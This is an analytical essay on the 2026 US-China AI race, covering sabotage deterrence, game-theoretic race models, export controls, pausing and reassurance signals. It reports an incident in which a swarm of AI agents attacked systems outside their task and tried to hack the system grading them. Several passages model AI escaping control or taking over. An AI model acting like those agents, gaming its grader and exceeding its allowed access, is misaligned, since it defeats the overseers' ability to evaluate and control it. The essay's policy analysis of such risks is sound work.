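Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduced the argument for MAIM to three claims and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones were true.

| Claim | Main reason for | Main reason against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence | 70% |
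| China will then set American AI back by at least six months | It could not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty | It would fear escalation, and may expect to catch up anyway | 60% |
| The United States will back down | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | AI work might continue at protected sites, or Washington might think Beijing was bluffing | 60% |

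Together these claims imply about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow American AI by six months or more. This estimate is sensitive to the probability given to each claim. It would be 51 per cent if each claim had an 80 per cent chance, and less than 13 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance.

A six-month delay would use up nearly the whole American lead if Chinese labs kept working. Delaney doubts that they could safely keep working, since sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would probably provoke American escalation. A China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Escalation is a danger in any case, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power and an attack could look more serious than the attacker intended. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers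 have paid little attention to how disrupting AI systems could threaten strategic stability.

Russia may be a more likely saboteur than China. Delaney thinks it may have more reason to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A leader that reached an understanding with China would therefore still have to consider Russia.

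### Sabotage in models and games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, which the two countries play once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. A country that sabotages gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Each country therefore sabotages, whatever it expects the other to do.

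Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and possible "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because it usually helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. With the invented payoffs, the threat of endless sabotage in return would keep both countries cooperating as long as each round counted for at least a third as much as the one before. If a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10, each round would have to count for nearly four fifths as much. If the weapon also ended the contest, there would be no later round in which to punish the sabotage.

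The last version of Root's model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These shared risks could make cooperation possible. In the illustration, suppose both countries lose 2 unless both cooperate. Each country then gets 3 for cooperating and only 2 for sabotage if its rival cooperates, but it should still choose sabotage if its rival does. This is the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon likewise found that shared fear could align the two countries' incentives, but only if they could verify each other's commitments.

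These models show what follows from given payoffs, but they cannot show what governments want or believe, so researchers also run games with human players. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the pace of AI change players' appetite for risk, and what stabilises or destabilises the competition. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are not yet reliable evidence of how often players would attack.

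Other exercises give more definite results on narrower questions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gives an advantage to whoever is first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger makes the related point that countries may behave unpredictably and frighten themselves because the race is about expectations for the future.

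RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players, including former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The designers wrote these attacks into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would carry them out. But the players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, which makes it doubtful that early sabotage would send a clear message.

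Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) analysed Intelligence Rising, a simulation of the AI race, and found that espionage and cyberwarfare were widespread and that players struggled to cooperate. Such games probably exaggerate how readily governments would attack, because players face no real consequences.

### Pressure through Taiwan

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* quotes a Pentagon assessment that China's military is refining options for taking Taiwan by force, possibly including a naval blockade. Any of these options could cut off the island's chip exports. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

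A long interruption would narrow the American lead only slowly. Suppose American labs have 16 units of compute and Chinese labs have one. If American labs got no new chips for two years while Chinese factories added half a unit a year, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead, so the compute advantage would fall from about 13 months to ten. If the ratio would otherwise have grown to 32, the interruption would reduce the advantage by more than six months. China would also lose its supply of foreign chips and risk war with the United States.

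Chips are unlikely to be Beijing's main reason for acting. War on the Rocks' *How Taiwan Activates Beijing's Chosen Fear* traces China's position on Taiwan to the Communist Party's reading of Chinese history as a cycle in which a rival regime either reconquers the centre or is destroyed. On this view, the threat of heavy losses may not deter a government that sees inaction as a danger to its survival.

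A crisis over Taiwan would also make other options easier to choose. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island had begun. Such attacks, which Mazarr finds hard to believe in peacetime, would then be part of a war that had started for other reasons.

### Pausing from behind

A trailing power can also ask the leader to stop. The request is not very convincing, because asking requires little sacrifice and the power that is behind gains most if both stop. *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues for a greater sacrifice, in which the trailing power stops first, without a deal, and proves that it has stopped.

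The argument assumes a race with a finish line. The first power to reach it either controls the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. Pausing before the finish makes losing control less likely. If the trailing power is going to lose the race anyway, it should want the leader to have its AI under control.

This holds under four conditions:

- The trailing power cannot catch up at current speeds.
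- The leader will not slow down out of caution by enough for the trailing power to overtake it.
- The trailing power would rather live under the leader than have AI take over.
- The finish line decides everything, so there is no useful prize for coming second.

The trailing power can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by pausing, even if the leader is unlikely to follow. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader will pause in response, and the leader's pause would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the trailing power's pause reduces the risk by 2 points on average.

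If the trailing power pauses, the leader should pause too, provided that it would know if its rival resumed, that the rival could not catch up once both resumed, and that no new method that might let it catch up will appear in the meantime. The leader does not need to think the risk is high, because it expects to win anyway and can resume whenever its rival does.

The first of the trailing power's conditions fails easily. Suppose the trailing power values winning at 10, living under the leader at 2 and an AI takeover at 0. The risk of a takeover is 20 per cent if the trailing power races and 15 per cent on average if it pauses. Pausing is then worth 1.7, and racing is better if the trailing power has even a 2 per cent chance of winning. If it expected the leader to treat it well, and so valued losing at 8, it would pause unless its chance of winning was above 25 per cent. How the leader would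 treat a defeated rival therefore matters more than the exact size of the takeover risk.

In late 2026 China does not clearly meet the first condition, because it is only about seven months behind and copies quickly. The fourth condition is also doubtful while nuclear deterrence holds. If China came to believe that the race had a finish line and that it could not get there first, it would have a motive to pause, but also the motive for sabotage that MAIM describes. The argument compares pausing only with racing, so it does not show that a trailing power should prefer a pause to sabotage.

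### Do export controls shorten the rival's patience?

The leader's efforts to widen its lead can push its rival towards these options. In the example, suppose the trailing power receives half the benefit this year and expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.4 to 0.38. Waiting is worth 3.24 and war 3.2, so it waits. Now suppose export controls cut its share this year to 0.45 and make it expect its chance of winning to fall to 0.36. Waiting is then worth only 3.04, less than war, so it would rather fight or look for a less destructive option with the same effect.

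Controls provoke the trailing power less once they have had most of their effect. If they have reduced its chance to 0.3 and it expects that chance to fall only to 0.28, war is worth 2.4 and waiting on the same reduced share is worth 2.47. So the dangerous period comes when controls suddenly tighten, before the trailing power has lost much of its ability to respond. A shortage of chips also makes sabotage less rewarding, because China would be less able to overtake while American labs recovered.

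The Cairo Review argues that the aggressive American approach to Chinese AI risks starting a conflict and undoing progress towards global rules on AI safety. There is little public sign so far that the controls have made Beijing less patient, and Chinese companies have responded by looking for ways around them. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

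That calm depends partly on workarounds that Washington is trying to close. The tighter rules on Asian data centres in autumn 2026 and the labs' defences against distillation both make it harder for China to follow closely, which is the trailing power's most peaceful option. The argument for pausing from behind requires Beijing to believe that it cannot win, and tighter controls could persuade it of that. But the controls would also give Chinese leaders less reason to expect the winner to treat them well, and without that expectation they would have little reason to pause.

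## Should the leader use its lead to slow down?

A leader can slow down without its rival's consent, whereas a trailing power that pauses has to hope that the leader will follow. If the leader's own AI might cause a disaster that ruins both powers, it could use part of its lead to work on safety and still finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an early version of this idea mathematically in 2016, with teams racing to build a powerful AI. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the model illustrated how competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. Teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, so a long lead looks like a safeguard.

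A simple model of a race between two teams shows how much safety a lead allows. Each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it finishes first. Care takes time, so a team's speed is its skill minus its care. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to either team. Losing to a team whose AI turns out safe is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much each team minds losing.

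Suppose the leader is ahead in skill by Δ and has a care level of *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own care below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the follower stays behind if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* equal to 1, the leader can take a care level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, the same lead allows a care level of 0.5, and doubling the lead allows full care. The leader can therefore take more care if it is further ahead or if its rival is less afraid of losing.

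### Running ahead, then stopping

In that race only the finish matters, and the leader loses nothing by arriving later. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that earn money throughout the race. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing things like the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. At full speed, a firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold, and a pause lets the threshold catch up.

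A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but only then, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the risky systems already exist. Each firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*.

Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on alone, in which both firms eventually keep to the safe pace. A firm that is behind races because its progress below the frontier adds no risk. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the safe pace, *g*. The leader may also stop at once or never stop. Racing ahead before stopping can benefit the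 leader when the risk rises with the distance above the threshold. If the risk is the same at any distance, the leader either stops at once or races for ever.

With constant risk, the choice between joint racing and joint pacing comes down to growth. Profits grow at *a* − *b* if both firms race and at *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when the risk per unit of time is at least

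(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

When *g* is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, this rate is 0.1. The model has no fixed unit of time, but if the unit is a year, the chance of disaster is just under 10 per cent a year.

When the risk is below 0.1, two firms that start level on the threshold will not pace for ever. Above 0.5, which is (1 − *g*)*a*, racing without limit is no longer stable, because a leader that slows alone values the added safety more than the profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a* it gives up. Between the two values, pacing and racing are both stable. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, because the result depends on what its rival does next.

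A leader that slows down can lose little even if its rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead and slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced all along. If the rival slows too, the leader ends up 7 per cent better off. The leader should therefore slow if it sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is low because the risk in the example is close to the level at which racing stops being stable.

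A longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. The table uses the earlier numbers, with future profits discounted at 0.3 a year and the leader starting on the safety threshold. Values are in years of the firm's present profit, and the lead is the time the follower would need at full speed to reach the leader's position.

| Risk rate per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing when level | Longest lead at which the leader slows |
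|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | never slows |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | about 7 months |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | about 14 months |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5 | about 23 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5 | any lead |

This reverses the older claim. Slowing down lets the follower catch up completely, so a leader with a longer lead gives up more profit. A leader that expects its lead to grow would therefore lose less profit by slowing down now than later.

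Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth when safety moves almost as fast as they could. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cut-off point falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.5 to 0.2.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments probably care more about relative strength, which in the model means that *b* is close to *a*. If *b* is 0.99, pacing can be stable at a risk of only 0.005 a year, but racing remains stable up to a risk of 0.5. Two rival governments would then almost always be in the range where either outcome is possible. A government should also count the lives lost in a disaster, whereas the firms in the model lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier.

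### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk, to represent the months that companies keep new models in-house. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps to the safe pace. With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month delay, a firm that cheats can build a three-month lead before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

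Pacing depends on the threat that both firms will race once one has cheated, and a long delay before they do so weakens that threat. With the numbers used in the table, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about seven months if the risk rate is 0.15, but only about three months if it is 0.12. If the risk rate is above 0.5, they can sustain it with any delay, because racing in secret is too dangerous to be worth it.

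Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An evaluator's reports on an American company would reassure its American competitors more easily than Beijing, which would have to trust an American organisation.

### A disaster that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a much bleaker account of a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides equally. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The winner gains 5 if the AGI is safe and the other player gains nothing, while a disaster means a loss of 20 for each. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 20 = −4, because the player that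 waits bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Each player therefore prefers to deploy, although it expects a net loss from doing so.

The expected loss of 4 from a disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so each player deploys once a safe AGI is worth more than 1.25, however bad a disaster would be. Deploying would be worthwhile in itself only above 6.25, and someone who counted both players' losses would wait until 11.25. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 6.25 a "suicide region". If each player lost 100 in a disaster instead of 20, the range would extend to 26.25.

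Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first may avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes holding back more attractive.

Confidence in one's own safety work strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose a player thinks its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a disaster means a loss of 20, going first adds a value of 2, because it keeps the rival's more dangerous system out of use. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy its AGI even if the AGI itself were worth nothing. Those most worried about disaster may therefore race hardest. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as company leaders who have justified racing in this way.

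The result depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the player holds back. If the rival would also hold back, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −1. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. This fits two nearly level powers better than it fits a leader seven months ahead, whose rival has nothing comparable to deploy yet. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was a long way from AGI, the leader could put safety first. So a lead makes caution possible in this model too, at least until the end of the race, when a trailing power that learned the leader was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

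### Changing the prize and the penalty

Tan proposes two ways to make the players wait. One is a private penalty. Before deployment, the developer would put a large sum in escrow or a catastrophe bond, and would lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification. The penalty would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster, or 40 in the example, to raise the threshold from 1.25 to 11.25. Tan admits that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

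The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 per cent of the value would have the same effect as the full penalty. The necessary share rises towards a half as the disaster grows worse. Tan refers to a proposed "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share the gains from AI.

A penalty could work among American companies because a regulator could hold their deposits, but no regulator has authority over both Washington and Beijing. A promise to share the prize has a commitment problem, since a winner that took everything could also refuse to share it.

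### What each side expects the other to do

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a more hopeful conclusion in RAND's study of the same race, in which each country chooses between normal and accelerated development. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries develop at the normal pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 2.4.

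Acceleration by either country also harms both, for example by risking loss of control of AGI. If this harm is below 2.4, each country accelerates whatever the other does. Above 2.4, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it, but mutual acceleration is also stable, however large the harm. A country whose rival is accelerating will suffer the harm anyway, so it may as well compete for the prize. The harm therefore cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model. The two models lead to the same choice against a rival that is certain to race, but differ on whether the rival's choice is still open.

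This is why Abraham and colleagues make restraint depend on verification. When they allow for repeated choices, restraint is also easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

### When only the leader slows

Both of these models treat the two powers as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows one to be ahead. Each state chooses between racing, with a 15 per cent risk that its AI escapes control if it wins, and a moratorium, which makes it slower but removes the risk. A state under a moratorium can still win in the model, so the moratorium is closer to full caution than to a complete stop.

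The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology. The harm from losing control is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Leader is cautious even if the follower races, when losing control costs more than | Follower is cautious if the leader is, when losing control costs more than |
|---|---|---|
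| 50 per cent | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 73 per cent | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 95 per cent | any cost | 2.4 |

A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to be careful and the follower less so. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, a leader with a 73 per cent chance of winning chooses caution and its rival races. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 56 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls from 15 per cent to under 7. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion". Opponents of an American slowdown fear it, but in the model the leader is still better off being careful.

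At parity, a cost between 0.8 and 2.2 creates the kind of trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

### Which model fits the United States and China?

The models differ mainly on whether a leader that slows alone makes anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from the most capable AI in existence, so a leader that slows reduces that danger at least until its rival catches up. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country imposes the full harm on both, so slowing alone achieves nothing. In Tan's model, the rival is ready to deploy at once, so restraint only changes whose AI causes the disaster.

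Fudenberg and Koh's assumption best fits the United States and China in late 2026, because American labs set the frontier and an American slowdown would postpone the most dangerous systems. The situation among American companies is closer to the one Tan describes. If Anthropic slowed alone, OpenAI could soon be building systems just as dangerous. Several companies share the American lead over China, so none of them can use it to slow down unless the others slow down too.

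The models also differ in what the loser gets. Tan and the moratorium calculation above assume that the loser gets nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning whether they lead or trail. A permanent advantage over a well-defended nuclear power looks unlikely, so losing a few months of lead is probably less serious than a winner-take-all model implies. But a government that believes the winner takes all may race anyway.

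### The 2026 argument over pacing

Amodei's September essay put a slowdown at the centre of American politics. He gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

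In his view, slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. The first was admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic did without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

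Several competitors supported him. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies delayed releases. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this longer delay before release would make pacing harder to sustain. Support also came from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, who had signed a statement on pacing in July.

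President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation but worried about giving up the American edge over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times, he calls the warnings a hoax, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses the risks as overblown.

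David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals, and said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. It could, but that may not be enough, because Fudenberg and Koh show that over a wide range of risk, a firm benefits from slowing only if its rival slows in response. Sacks's charge of self-interest is stronger, since limits on speed would suit a company that is already ahead.

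On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a committee of each company's board, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is not legally enforceable, and the reported terms include no limit on speed. Trump said the same day that there will be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. This is Tan's winner-take-all assumption, and Trump has more power than anyone else to decide whether the United States slows.

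Tan also predicted that a limited accident, or "warning shot", would not slow a race unless it changed what the players stood to win or lose. The Hugging Face incident is a partial test of this prediction. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but the accord did not change what the winner stands to gain. If outside evaluators gain real access, though, companies will find it harder to race in secret.

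### Is a lead of months enough?

The strongest objection to a slowdown is that the American lead is too short. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the democracies cannot gain more time than the length of their lead if they slow down alone. With a seven-month lead and Chinese labs at full speed, American labs could work at half speed for 14 months before Chinese labs caught up, or at a quarter speed for a little over nine. In both cases, American labs would reach the level they had at that point seven months later than at full speed.

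This explains why Amodei combines pacing with measures to lengthen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. At best, these measures might stretch the lead to 13 or 14 months, enough for the lower end of what Amodei wants. They could also make Beijing less patient.

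Others think the present lead is long enough to allow a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that the West could pace AI development without losing its dominance, because China is too far behind. But he doubts that pacing will happen, given how both governments have reacted. He quotes the Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

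Waiting for a longer lead before slowing could also be a mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is further ahead has more to lose by slowing, so a government that thinks a seven-month lead is too short to slow down could later think a two-year lead is too valuable to give up.

In the worked example from earlier sections, the trailing power's chance of winning a war falls from 0.4 to 0.3 if the leader continues at full speed, and waiting is worth 7.34 to the leader. If the leader slows enough that its rival's chance falls only to 0.38, waiting is worth 6.76, about 8 per cent less. The slowdown would be worth this loss if it reduced the chance of a disaster in which both powers lost everything by about eight percentage points. It would also give the trailing power a reason not to attack, because waiting would be worth 3.24 to it instead of 2.66, slightly more than the 3.2 it could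 expect from fighting. The four models omit this second benefit because the trailing power cannot attack in any of them.

In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He concedes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

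A limit on recursive self-improvement could set the leader back by far more than a few months, because the leader could lose its best chance to pull away. But the limit would also give Beijing less reason to act early.

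## Can the leader give its rival a reason to wait?

A limit on self-improving AI would calm Beijing because it would hold back the American lead. The United States could also try to calm Beijing while its lead keeps growing. Karl Mueller writes in the RAND collection that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The leading power can therefore lower the risk of attack by convincing its rival that peace would be safer than it expects.

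Patell and Guest give the most detailed account of how the leader might give its rival a reason to wait. They call threatening another state's survival "trampling", and they call a US policy of not doing so, even if AI made it easy, "restraint". Under this policy, the United States would not have to slow down or give up its lead. The policy mostly concerns the government, even though companies build the AI, because rivals may see little difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go better than any person, as a sign of American state power.

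### Signals that cost something

An aggressive government can give private assurances as easily as a peaceful government can. A costly signal is harder to fake. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, which differ in when the leader bears the cost and whether keeping its word spares it that cost.

| Signal | When the leader pays | If it keeps its promise | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow never to use AI against another state's sovereignty, which would be embarrassing to break |
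| Sunk cost | Now | It has paid anyway | Research on making AI systems reliably respect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | It pays anyway | A permanent staff of auditors who check military AI systems |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the cost back | AI chips placed in a foreign country, which may seize them if the promise is broken |

A public vow relies on somebody punishing the government if it breaks its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it, and other countries could do little to a state with overwhelming power.

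A government can fund research and audits without anyone else's cooperation, but they prove little if it would have paid for them anyway. Companies already want their models to follow a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, so adding respect for sovereignty to it would be a weak signal. The two governments would also disagree about what sovereignty covers, since Beijing counts Taiwan as Chinese territory.

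### Why an aggressive leader would make the same promise

Patell and Guest model a leader that may be restrained or aggressive and a rival that cannot tell which. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now. If the leader obtains overwhelming power and uses it against the rival, the rival loses 100. An aggressive leader gains 50 from doing so, and a restrained one gains nothing.

Suppose also that the leader would lose 5 in reputation if it broke a public promise. A restrained leader makes the promise and keeps it. An aggressive leader would be attacked immediately and lose 20 if it admitted its aims, so it makes the same promise, waits, and then breaks it for a net gain of 45. The promise therefore doesn't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces.

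A leader can't prove its restraint by spending money in advance. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive leader would spend up to 70, because it would also keep its chance to gain 50. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. The same is true of instalment costs, because the leader pays them however it behaves.

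A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it is larger than the gain from breaking it. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader gets −10 by breaking its word and 0 by keeping it. Both kinds of leader then keep the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which one it faces. In principle, both tying hands and reducible costs can achieve this, provided the penalty is at least as large as the gain from overwhelming power.

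A promise does reveal the leader's aims in one case. An aggressive leader might prefer to fight now because it fears leaving its power unused while its rival catches up. In the example, it would refuse to promise if the penalty were at least 70 and it valued this fear at 20 or more. A rival that saw the leader refuse would have good reason to worry.

### Larger stakes and new governments

A large enough penalty is hard to design because AI changes the value of whatever the leader puts at risk. Suppose the United States staked $1 trillion, about 3 per cent of its present economy. If AI then made the economy grow by 30 per cent a year for ten years, $1 trillion would be only about 0.25 per cent of it. A penalty that looks severe today could therefore be trivial by the time it is needed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

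They suggest that chips might make a better stake than money. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and still use them remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely. The host could destroy them if Washington broke its promise. A dominant United States might try to take them by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it moved against its rival. A stake large enough to deter an aggressive president may still be too large for Congress to accept.

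The other difficulty is that the leader's intentions can change. In the example, even a rival that knows the present leader is restrained will wait only if it thinks the chance of the leader turning aggressive is at most 20 per cent, which is the loss from war (20) divided by the loss from subjugation (100). If each American presidential election had a 10 per cent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the chance of getting at least one over three elections would be 27 per cent, which is above that threshold. A president may also become more aggressive as dominance gets closer.

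Regular diplomacy helps a little because it keeps the rival up to date on American aims. Laws last longer than governments, so Patell and Guest also propose giving Congress a greater say over the use of force. The Trump administration said it did not need approval from Congress for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a strike by AI-controlled weapons that ended within hours might fall outside it on both counts.

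Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon published special rules for weapons that AI had designed, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

### Removing the option of attack

A leader could instead make itself unable to trample anyone, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. If Beijing were certain that the guarantee would hold, it would no longer matter who was president.

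Beijing would find it very hard to be certain. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The American government could obtain the weights of American models, so Chinese inspectors would have to check the models repeatedly. They would also have to rule out secret models, which might mean tracking most large computing clusters in the United States.

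A guarantee would also have to cover AI's discoveries and the systems it helps to build. A system that refused to design weapons could still discover a material that made submarines easier to find, or help to train a successor without the restriction. Preventing this might mean giving up much useful research. A method for permanently fixing a principle in every future generation of AI would itself be dangerous, because people could also use it to fix bad principles, and developers might be unable to correct mistakes.

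Patell and Guest consider restrictions on weapons as well as on AI. One option is "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Some nuclear weapons already carry electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation, but these restrain individuals, not the state. A shield would have to detect whether an attack was under way, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to feed it false information. A rule about location, such as a missile switching itself off if it entered a rival's airspace, would be simpler to check. But these weapons would reassure China only if they made up a large share of the American arsenal.

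Another proposal would punish the leader automatically. If sensors detected a first strike by the United States, a switch might cut the power to its own main military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism. A complaint of a serious violation started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The American version would need protection against false alarms, which an enemy could try to cause. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and they do not claim that it should.

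### How much reassurance is enough?

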